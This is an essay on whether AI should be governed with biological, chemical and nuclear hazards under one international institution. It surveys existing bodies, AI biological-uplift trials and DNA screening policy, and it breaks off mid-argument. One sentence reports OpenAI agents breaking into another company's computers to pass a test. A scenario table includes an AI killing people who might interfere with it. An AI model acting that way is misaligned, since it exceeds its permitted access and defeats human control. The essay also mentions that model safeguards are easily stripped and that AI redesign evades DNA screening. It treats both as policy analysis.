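# Whether AI should share one international institution with biological, nuclear and other catastrophic hazards

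## The hazards, their separate institutions, and what joining them would mean

Researchers often group nuclear war, chemical and biological weapons, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) together as global catastrophic risks, meaning risks of death or damage on a worldwide scale. Governments deal with them separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, and the World Health Organization (WHO) monitors disease outbreaks. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. In 2025 the UN established a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI.

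One proposal is to place AI and the other hazards under a single international institution. Supporters argue that the hazards overlap. An AI system might help someone make a biological weapon, and a body that follows only AI or only biology could miss it. Inspectors and risk analysts in different fields may need similar skills, and AI may itself be useful for monitoring the other hazards. Emergency planners call this the all-hazards approach, which means planning for several catastrophes together because they share causes, methods or responses. Opponents answer that the hazards differ in ways that matter to an institution, such as what an inspector can check, who owns the technology, what has to stay secret and which states must give something up.

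"Joining" could mean something as weak as two agencies exchanging reports every month, or as strong as merging them into one. A good argument for exchanging reports is not enough to justify a merger.

### A map of who governs what

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) is the widest survey of the present arrangement. Rhodes and Kemp, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, wrote it in 2019 for the Global Challenges Foundation. They counted a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity or more.

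They listed eight hazards: AI, asteroid impact, climate change, nuclear warfare, solar geoengineering, super-volcanic eruptions, unknown risks, and a combined category for pandemics and biological and chemical warfare. They added two "drivers", inequality and ecological collapse, which leave societies more vulnerable. For each hazard they mapped the regime complex, which is political scientists' term for several overlapping institutions that govern the same problem with none in charge. The maps include more than multilateral treaties. Deals between pairs of states make up much of the nuclear map, and the volcano map consists mostly of scientists' networks. They then recorded what the institutions for each hazard cover, what they leave out and what needs attention.

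Rhodes and Kemp's main finding is that governance is fragmented, both within and between hazards, and that no central body has the power to coordinate responses to these risks or to foresee them. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction concentrates on natural disasters of less than catastrophic size, so it does not fill this role. Rhodes and Kemp also found no international law that dealt directly with the development of highly capable AI systems.

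This only partly supports the case for joining. The lack of a central body does not show that one would do better, and the survey has examples on both sides. Asteroid monitoring seems to work quite well with a UN committee, a small secretariat and a network of space agencies. The UN Environment Programme is supposed to coordinate the UN's environmental treaties but has often struggled to do so, partly because it lacks resources. Rhodes and Kemp treated pandemics, biological weapons and chemical weapons as one category because their governance overlaps so much, which is some evidence for joining those hazards. They put AI in a category of its own. At the UN, they call for mechanisms to coordinate foresight, risk reduction, response and recovery, which is much less than a merger.

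### The bodies that exist

The staff and funding figures in that survey are now seven years old. More recent ones appear in the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the OPCW's budget decision (2025), a background paper on the Convention by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), and UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 (2025), which set up the two AI bodies. The institutions differ greatly in staff and funding.

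| Body | Money and staff | Powers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | €442.1 million regular budget for 2026, with €171.4 million for verification | Inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material | IAEA |
| OPCW | €82.9 million for 2026, with €33.2 million for verification; about 500 staff in 2019 | Inspects chemical industry; can investigate alleged use of chemical weapons | OPCW; Rhodes and Kemp |
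| BWC Implementation Support Unit | Four posts, at the expense of the treaty's parties | Services meetings and collects states' annual declarations; no inspections | BWC Implementation Support Unit |
| WHO | More than 800 collaborating centres in 80 countries in 2019 | Oversees the International Health Regulations; runs outbreak alert and response networks | Rhodes and Kemp |
| UN AI panel and Global Dialogue | 40 panel members; support from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | One "non-prescriptive" summary report and one meeting of up to two days each year | UN General Assembly |

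The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that gives it most of its inspection work. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the agency's inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. These checks, called safeguards, take 39% of the agency's operating budget. The rest goes to nuclear power, uses of nuclear science in medicine and farming, safety, development aid and administration.

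The agency is short of money. Its 180 member states froze the 2026 budget at the 2025 figure, a 3.8% cut after inflation, and the G77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries, complained in February that the draft for 2027 repeated the cut. The regular budget also did not cover about €188 million of the work planned for 2026. In June the European Union (2026) told the agency's Board of Governors that it was deeply concerned by the Director General's warning that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August and that more than half of the members had not yet paid their contributions for the year.

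At the OPCW, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), 32 states were in arrears when the members adopted the latest budget. There would be no spare money for a new AI division inside either inspectorate. The OPCW budget provides for 210 inspections of chemical industry in 2026 and 241 in 2027. The Convention also allows "challenge inspections", in which one member asks the OPCW to inspect another at short notice. This is, on paper, the strongest power that any of the five arrangements has.

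The BWC has 189 parties, but no one is responsible for checking whether they comply. Talks on a verification regime failed in the early 2000s. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto there. Parties are also supposed to submit yearly declarations about their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, and by September 2025, 108 had done so for the previous year. According to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), the parties' annual meeting in December 2025 could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure.

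The parties have, however, been negotiating since 2023 over how to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events, in *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), reported at the end of August that delegates had settled most of the text, including much of the language on what future talks about verification might cover. They have five working days left, in December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that began the process, warned that without agreement it "risks imploding", and a few delegates have begun to ask openly whether another forum might work better. Putting AI and biological hazards under one institution would therefore mean joining AI to a regime whose own future form is unsettled. Still, CBW Events also pointed out that biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century as many commentators feared, so it would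 be a mistake to write the treaty off as a failure.

The WHO treats biological hazards as a health problem. Its International Health Regulations require countries to maintain basic capacities for detecting and containing outbreaks. Its networks would probably play a large part in detecting an attack, since a deliberate outbreak may at first look much like a natural one. But the WHO depends on countries' willingness to share, and in 2006 and 2007 the international exchange of influenza samples broke down. Its response included a new framework with a virus-tracing system and stockpiles of vaccines and treatments for developing countries.

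The arrangements for AI are the newest and least developed. The General Assembly confined both the panel and the Global Dialogue to civilian AI, and it may reconsider their terms in its 2027–28 session. The panel's members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist. The panel presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Four parts of the UN system shared the secretariat work for the Dialogue, according to the United Nations (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as priorities there, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue has a way to find out whether a company has crossed a red line.

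The "existing resources" mentioned in the founding resolution are also unlikely to help much. For 2025 the Secretary-General asked for $8.5 million to start carrying out the Pact for the Future, the broad agreement that led to the AI bodies. He got $2.9 million and seven posts for the entire Pact, IISD found. The UN's regular budget for 2026 then cut almost 19% of staff posts, according to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*.

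### Five functions, four degrees

"Governing" a hazard covers several jobs, and an institution may do some of them and leave the rest alone. Five are worth keeping apart:

- assessing: gathering evidence on how large a risk is and how it is changing
- setting standards: writing the rules that states or companies should follow
- verifying: checking, by inspection, accounting or measurement, whether they do follow them
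- responding: acting to limit the damage once something has gone wrong
- enforcing: imposing costs on those who break the rules

The UN's AI panel only makes assessments. The OPCW verifies compliance and helps members that suffer a chemical attack. The WHO makes assessments, sets standards and responds to emergencies, but it has no weapons inspectors.

Enforcement is already shared to some extent. None of these bodies can itself impose sanctions on a state, and serious breaches of the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties can all end up before the Security Council. Scientific assessment, by contrast, is being divided among separate panels. In late 2024, before the AI panel existed, diplomats on the General Assembly's budget committee were already working out the cost of a separate 21-member scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, according to the United Nations.

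How closely institutions are joined is a separate question from what work they do together. In the loosest arrangement, coordination, separate bodies exchange information and plan together. A shared service is one unit, such as a laboratory or an incident desk, that works for several separate bodies. An umbrella body is one organisation with separate divisions, rules and memberships for each hazard. A full merger has a single mandate, budget, membership and governing board for all the hazards.

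A full merger would demand more of some states than an umbrella body would. Israel, for example, is a member of the IAEA but has never signed the BWC. Under an umbrella body, it could remain a member for nuclear purposes and stay outside the biological regime. A full merger would make it choose between accepting the biological obligations and leaving the nuclear body. Every state with a similar gap in its commitments would face the same choice, and including AI would add another set of obligations to accept.

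What institutions do together and how closely they join vary independently. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN agency for farming and food, has joined with other agencies for research, standards and warning, in a different form each time and without merging with any of them. The FAO and the IAEA run the Joint FAO/IAEA Centre of Nuclear Techniques in Food and Agriculture, which has its own laboratories. They share the scientists and equipment, but each keeps its own board, budget and members. The FAO and the WHO set up a joint commission, the Codex Alimentarius, to write food standards. The FAO, the WHO and the world animal health organisation also take part in an early-warning system for diseases that pass between animals and people, in which they mainly pool information.

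Something similar is possible for AI. A laboratory could measure "uplift", meaning how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task such as growing a dangerous virus, and report its results to both an AI agency and the WHO. This would link the two institutions closely in assessment but leave verification, enforcement and the governing boards unchanged. Conversely, states could create a single governing board for all the hazards, yet the nuclear and AI inspectors beneath it might share neither staff nor methods. A proposal to "join" AI to other hazards is therefore hard to judge without knowing which functions it would join, and how closely in each case.

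### Joining hazards and centralising AI

A more common proposal, easily confused with this one, is an international agency for AI alone. Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, argued for a version of this agency in July 2026. No multilateral body, he wrote, has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, although British and American government institutes already test new models under voluntary agreements with the companies. He would start with a small UN evaluation unit, built from assets such as the UN's computing centre, and invite the companies to extend those agreements to it. His model is the IAEA, which the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept in the 1950s although they held most of the technology between them.

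Accascina uses the IAEA as a model. He does not suggest that nuclear inspectors should take on AI, or that the two bodies should share members, money or laboratories. His unit would centralise AI governance without joining it to the governance of any other hazard. The 2026 calls for an international AI institution need sorting by whether they would also join AI to other hazards. The dangers of concentrating authority over AI count against a central AI agency whether or not it also covers biological or nuclear hazards.

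Institutions can also be joined without being centralised. The British and American institutes could pass what they learn about biological uplift to the WHO's outbreak specialists under a written agreement, which would link the assessment of AI and biological hazards without creating a world agency for AI. The WHO and the animal health organisation already have similar agreements to give technical support to the UN Secretary-General's investigations of alleged chemical and biological attacks.

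## The argument from AI-enabled biological threats

Many people who want to join AI to another hazard start from the fear that AI will help someone cause an epidemic on purpose. Getting from this fear to a single institution takes four premises:

1. AI raises the risk of a biological attack.
2. The added risk falls into a gap between the bodies that deal with AI and the bodies that deal with biology.
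3. Closing the gap takes rules that cover AI and biology together.
4. Such rules need one institution to run them.

A reader could accept the first three premises and still prefer separate institutions. Most of the research concerns the first premise, and even proof that AI makes attacks more likely would not show that the fourth is true.

### How much AI helps an attacker

AI systems began to outscore biologists on written tests in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores for the Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used set of 322 such questions. Leading experts averaged 22%, novices helped by a language model got 28%, and the latest models alone got 55% to 61%. The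 novices may have had older models, but people probably also leave much of what a model could tell them out of their answers.

A written test cannot show whether a beginner could do the work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that question. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups: 77 used the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 used the internet alone. For eight weeks, both groups worked without a teacher on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

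The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign of uplift, but it could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, while outside experts and forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

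Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the chance by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

Some of the smaller results do suggest that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit behind the trial, concluded with some confidence that there was no large effect, but saw signs of a modest one. That seems a fair reading for the models of mid-2025.

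The trial's implications for the models of late 2026 are harder to judge. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so ordinary users would have got less help. They also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so no participant had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry a project through from start to finish. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a beginner could complete a whole project, with or without AI.

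The models may have helped so little because novices lacked tacit knowledge, the feel for bench work that people acquire by doing it. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge were the main obstacle, better models might not change much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think-tank RAND carried out the analysis jointly. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, also told the Hindustan Times that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong".

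Developers can correct a model's wrong advice more easily than they can give a beginner practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues chart a rise in the accuracy of models' advice between mid-2025 and 2026, so the trial probably understates how much current models could help a beginner. Nobody can work out by how much from transcripts alone, because the beginner still has to carry out the advice. Only another trial with newer models would measure how well beginners do that.

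Machines may take over some of the handwork too. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, had a model write programs for a laboratory robot and showed it the error messages until the programs ran. The robot then assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts. Three attempts are few, and this was a standard procedure in a working laboratory, but the result weakens the assumption that a lack of hand skills will always hold a novice back.

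AI can also help people who already have the skills. Companies that make DNA to order usually compare each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains that this may stop working because AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function without resembling anything in the database. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested this in 2025 in a project led from Microsoft and published the results in *Science*. They used AI tools to redesign proteins from known toxins and viruses and found that commercial screening software missed many of the new versions. The software's makers then issued patches that caught most of them, but not all.

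The Microsoft project exposed a weakness in screening, but the team worked entirely on computers and did not make the redesigned toxins, so nobody learned whether they would work. Biologists have since shown that some AI designs do work in harmless settings. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had helped design complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Specialists with a laboratory did this work, so it is evidence about what experts can do with AI, not about what novices can do.

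In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, the Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent. Being unable to rule out such help is a much weaker finding than showing that the models would provide it. The companies relied partly on test scores like those above, and the trial later gave reason to doubt that such scores predict success in the laboratory. Each company also sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has reached it, so the decisions are hard to compare.

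These safeguards protect only the models that a company runs on its own computers. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, described tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Her team found that these models were comparable to the leading closed models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and almost trivial. The trial's use of unfiltered models was therefore more realistic than it may seem.

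A biological attack requires intent as well as capability. Most people do not want to commit terrorism, as David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with long-term risks, remarked in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. According to the same article, those who do rarely have the biological expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees this as a reason for concern, because if lack of skill is what holds malicious people back, a tool that supplies the skill removes that protection. He could be right, but this is a prediction. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI system acting on its own has ever started a biological-weapons project.

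A modest version of the first premise holds. AI probably adds to the risk, but the best measurement comes from models more than a year old and has a very wide interval.

### One case, from model to outbreak

A hypothetical case helps test the second premise. A man with no government backing asks an AI model for help with a dangerous virus. He orders DNA from a supplier in another country, works in a laboratory in a third, and causes an outbreak that spreads to several more countries.

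If he uses a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer has the most direct control. It can refuse his requests, close his account and call the police. The British or American government institute may have tested the model before release, under a voluntary agreement. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce severe risks. The UN's new AI panel and Global Dialogue have no authority here. If he downloads an open-weight model instead, the developer cannot see or stop what he does with it.

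The next person who could stop him works for the DNA supplier. Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen orders and customers. Gammack calls this largely an honour system, and a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

The United States has begun to replace voluntary screening of DNA orders with rules. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy under which anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that campaigns on nuclear and biological threats, describes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and run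 orders above a minimum length through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test and approve. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it would not apply to the man in this case because he has no federal grant and his supplier may not be American. American biosecurity specialists have similar worries, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. She added that people can modify DNA without ordering it from scratch.

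Authority over a laboratory belongs to the country where it is located. National regulators license work with dangerous pathogens, and the laboratory's own biosafety staff oversee it day to day. The BWC requires its parties to prohibit and prevent biological weapons on their territory, and Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges all states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. But no international body has a general right to inspect laboratories. The WHO publishes guidance on laboratory safety but regularly inspects only the two laboratories that hold the remaining stocks of smallpox virus.

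Once people fall ill, hospitals and national health agencies respond first. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. The WHO can then send help if the government accepts it. If a state suspects an attack, it can ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate, and the WHO would provide technical support. Finding and prosecuting the attacker would be a job for national police.

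So some body has authority at almost every step, at least in countries with working regulators. The BWC's ban also covers a virus that AI helped to design, because it prohibits biological weapons "whatever their origin or method of production". Most of the gaps in this case lie within biology or within AI. Privately funded buyers escape the American DNA policy because Congress has not passed a law to cover them, and the BWC has no inspectors because its parties never agreed to have any. An AI division would not change either fact, and a biological division would not help anyone recall an open-weight model.

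Three problems do fall between the two fields:

- DNA suppliers need to know what AI design tools can do in time to update their screening, and the people who learn it first usually work on the tools.
- A developer may notice a worrying conversation and a DNA supplier an odd order. Neither proves much alone, and neither company knows what the other has seen.
- After an outbreak, a developer's chat records might help to trace its source. WHO and UN investigators cannot demand them and would have to rely on national police and courts.

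All three concern information that one side has and the other needs, so the second premise is partly true. But the gap is smaller than the phrase "AI-enabled biological threats" suggests.

### Rules for each step and rules for both

The third premise is that closing this gap requires joint rules. RAND's own strategy against a pandemic-scale attack shows how much separate rules can do. It has four parts: limit access to dangerous information, keep materials such as DNA from the wrong people, detect misuse early, and respond fast enough and trace an attack well enough to deter the next attacker. Guerra favors using all four on the grounds that people will find ways around any one of them.

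Some arithmetic makes the point clearer. Suppose that an attacker has to pass four independent barriers, with chances *p*₁ to *p*₄. His overall chance of success is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

If AI raises his chance at the first barrier by 40%, and better DNA screening halves his chance at the second, his overall chance of success falls by 30% (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). The DNA regulator would not need to know anything about AI. Gronvall similarly advises spending more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

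The same formula gives the best argument for looking at AI and biology together. If AI helped by 40% at each of the four barriers, the total would rise by a factor of 1.4⁴, or about 3.8, but a regulator responsible for one barrier would see only the 40%. Hong and colleagues did not find this compounding in their trial. They estimated 1.32 for the whole core sequence, about the same as for a single task. But the sequence covered only bench work, and Guerra says the risk across the whole path is very hard to test. Someone should probably be assessing the full path, which is a reason to share assessment but leaves open who should write the rules for each step.

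DNA screening is the clearest case of a rule that has to account for both AI and biology. Software that checks for similarity to known pathogens will miss some AI-designed sequences, so the standard has to be based on what a sequence does. The American government had planned to make this change on 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance for suppliers had not appeared. The November policy then replaced the old framework and made NIST responsible for maintaining the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for recognising them.

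This is still a rule for DNA suppliers. AI researchers' part is to supply difficult test cases, which the Microsoft team did in 2025 without any new treaty or agency. A rule that developers must report suspected weapons work would be more of a joint rule for AI and biology, since someone would have to decide what counts as suspicious biology and who receives the report. So would a rule that a developer must pass biological tests before it releases a model's weights. The third premise holds for a few rules like these. For most of the path, ordinary biological rules would be enough if governments adopted and enforced them.

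### Whether joint rules need one institution

James Lewis (2026), writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think-tank, doubts that governments could agree even on the rules. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, he considers calls for an international agreement on the subject unrealistic and names three conditions that one would have to meet. The parties must share a sense of danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They must also agree that the danger calls for action, and in August 2026 Lewis thought China and Russia were unwilling to discuss it seriously. The group must also be small, because each additional participant makes agreement harder.

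For this last reason, Lewis would not start at the UN, and he would not let companies take part as the equals of states. He thinks an agreement without China would have limited value but warns that China might join talks mainly to slow American progress.

Lewis's judgement of China and Russia depends on politics, which can change within months. His point about numbers is more durable and counts heavily against a single institution, which would need a great many states to agree on several hazards at once. The parties to the BWC have only one subject to deal with and a treaty half a century old, yet they could not agree on rules of procedure at their last annual meeting.

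Lewis is less convincing about the threat. He writes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, and that AI does not change the difficulties of using them or the reasons not to. He mentions only two uses, in a salad bar and a subway car, and leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 and Japan's biological attacks in China during the Second World War. Only nine of the 153 beginners in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks, which suggests that the work is not easy, at least for amateurs. He is right, though, that spreading a disease on purpose is a separate problem from making the agent, and the trial did not test it.

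A narrow rule could avoid most of Lewis's objections because it would not need a worldwide negotiation. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that if the United States made DNA screening a condition of selling to its market, foreign suppliers would have a financial reason to comply. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and Hopkins recommends aligning the American rules with international technical standards. A requirement to catch AI-designed sequences could spread through trade in the same way.

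The United States is not currently using most of this leverage. A supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore the November policy, and a future president can revise it. NIST may also not get the funding its new duties depend on. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier and benchtop manufacturer selling to American or foreign customers. The law would also authorise NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation for the whole market. A supplier that doesn't want American customers could still avoid the law, so other governments would also have to act.

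NIST is a useful example for the fourth premise because it already works on both hazards. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American institute that tests AI models. One agency does both jobs, but AI developers and DNA suppliers do not have to follow a single set of rules.

Britain has joined AI and biosecurity work more closely in an AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build biological weapons. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to the Hindustan Times. The companies could provide two-thirds of the funding for a lab that studies the risks of their own products, which is a reason to check its independence. Britain could set up the lab without waiting for a new international organisation.

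If national institutes agreed to share their test results with the WHO, they could also send them to the people who write screening standards. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks. This would extend a biological regime to a new source of danger without requiring the treaty's parties to take on the rest of AI governance.

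The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. DNA screening rules, which are the furthest along, need AI expertise and a government willing to enforce them. Reporting and release rules for AI developers would need closer cooperation, perhaps including a shared incident desk, but they still would not need a common membership or governing board.

### Whether the argument extends to nuclear weapons

AI could also explain nuclear physics to a beginner, but this would matter much less than similar help with biology. The basic principles of a nuclear weapon have been public for decades. Attackers lack plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which normally takes a large industrial effort to produce and which a chatbot cannot provide. The IAEA's accounting for nuclear material would therefore remain useful however good AI's advice became. Biology has no equally scarce ingredient, so preventing an attack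 depends heavily on attackers' lack of skill and on DNA suppliers.

The main worry about AI and nuclear weapons concerns the states that already have them. Armed forces might use AI to interpret satellite and radar data, or to advise commanders on how to respond. A system could report an attack that is not happening, or leave leaders with less time to question what they see. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missile launches that had not taken place, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A future officer might trust an AI system's warning too readily.

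| | AI and biological weapons | AI and nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Main worry | Individuals or small groups gain skills they lacked; experts evade DNA screening | A nuclear-armed state misreads a warning or decides too fast |
| Hardest thing to obtain | Practical skill, and DNA where suppliers screen well | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium |
| Who would have to follow a new rule | AI developers, DNA suppliers, laboratories | The governments and armed forces of nine states |
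| Who can check today | National regulators, for part of the path | No international body |

AI's links to biological weapons and to nuclear weapons need different remedies. Laboratories can measure how much AI helps people with biological work by running tests with volunteers and harmless materials, and companies can act on the results. Nuclear warning and command systems are among the most secret things a state owns, and the IAEA has no authority over them. The UN's AI panel has none either, because the General Assembly confined it to civilian AI, so combining it with the IAEA would join two bodies that lack the relevant power.

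Lewis's preference for a small group makes sense here. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they did not need a new institution to do so. Neither government gave the other a way to verify that humans keep this control, and a biological inspectorate or a DNA-screening standard would not provide one.

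## Whether expertise carries over from one hazard to another

A shared institution could make sense even for largely unrelated hazards if the same people could work on all of them. Few people study extreme risk for a living. Supporters of a shared institution argue that much of what these people know is general, such as how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, or how to manage an emergency. If so, a single body could move its specialists to wherever they were most needed, while separate bodies would each have to hire their own or go without.

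The argument depends on how much of the skill is general. A reactor engineer who joins an AI team might become useful in a month or need ten years. Even people who can move easily between fields don't need a single employer, because agencies can lend each other staff.

### The all-hazards case

Rumtin Sepasspour's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023) sets out the broader case for treating these risks together. Sepasspour worked in the Australian prime minister's department and co-founded Global Shield, which campaigns for this kind of policy. He starts from ordinary disaster management, where floods and earthquakes both leave people needing shelter, clean water and medical care. He argues that global catastrophes also often call for similar responses.

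He distinguishes overarching policy from cross-cutting policy. Overarching policy manages catastrophic risks as a set. For example, a government might rank all the risks in one assessment or use one protocol for issuing warnings. Cross-cutting policy deals with a single subject, such as health care, that affects several risks. Better hospitals would reduce the harm from many catastrophes, and planners should also allow for catastrophes that could overwhelm those hospitals.

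Overarching policy gives some support to a joint body because it needs someone responsible for all the risks. Cross-cutting policy mostly needs the people who already run hospitals, power grids and foreign ministries to think about more hazards. Sepasspour lists ten such fields, including finance and culture, and no single institution could run them all. He recommends that experts study the risks together, funders pay for the work, advocates demand it, and policymakers write the policies, but none of these recommendations calls for one international body.

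To see how similar the hazards are, it helps to look at how people might stop each of them. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, then at Oxford, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. As with the barriers to a biological attack, the chances multiply, so the chance that a risk causes extinction is

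*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*,

where *c* is the chance that it becomes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues then classify five scenarios by how each gets past the three layers.

| Scenario | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it ends humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
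| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Malice | Spreads step by step | People carry it everywhere |
| An asteroid causes an "impact winter" | Nature | Global almost at once | Ruins the habitat |
| A false alarm causes nuclear war and nuclear winter | Accident | A few decisions have huge effects | Ruins the habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear | Conflict | A few decisions have huge effects | Civilisation never recovers |
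| An AI system kills people who might interfere with it | Unforeseen harm | One technical advance has huge effects | The system pursues survivors |

The AI scenario and the engineered virus differ in every column, although supporters of a shared institution cite AI and biology together more often than any other pair. AI has more in common with nuclear war, because in both cases the damage could grow enormously in one step. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might instead spread quickly in stages, which would make it more like an epidemic.

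Cotton-Barratt and colleagues put AI under unforeseen harm because in 2020 they knew of no algorithm that could behave this way. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers while trying to pass a test. That looks more like what they call an accident, a harm that people knew was possible but did not intend. Their remedies for accidents include failsafe systems, strict routines and lessons from organisations with good safety records, which also apply to reactors and virus laboratories. Preventing AI harm may therefore have more in common with preventing the other hazards than the table suggests.

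### Estimating what has never happened

One team can assess very different hazards. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, covers AI, asteroids and comets, sudden climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its researchers concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, though not from asteroids or supervolcanoes. A body that follows only one hazard could not make this comparison. But the evidence behind the estimates differs considerably between hazards.

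Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident with probabilistic risk assessment. They list events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, and draw a tree of what follows if each safety system works or fails. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 attempts, the two should coincide about once in a million years. The engineers may never have seen this accident, but they have decades of records on pipes and pumps. The method goes wrong when one cause disables several parts at once, as at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators.

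These records are about reactors. Nobody has similar data on how leaders decide to launch missiles, so the method is hard to apply even to nuclear war.

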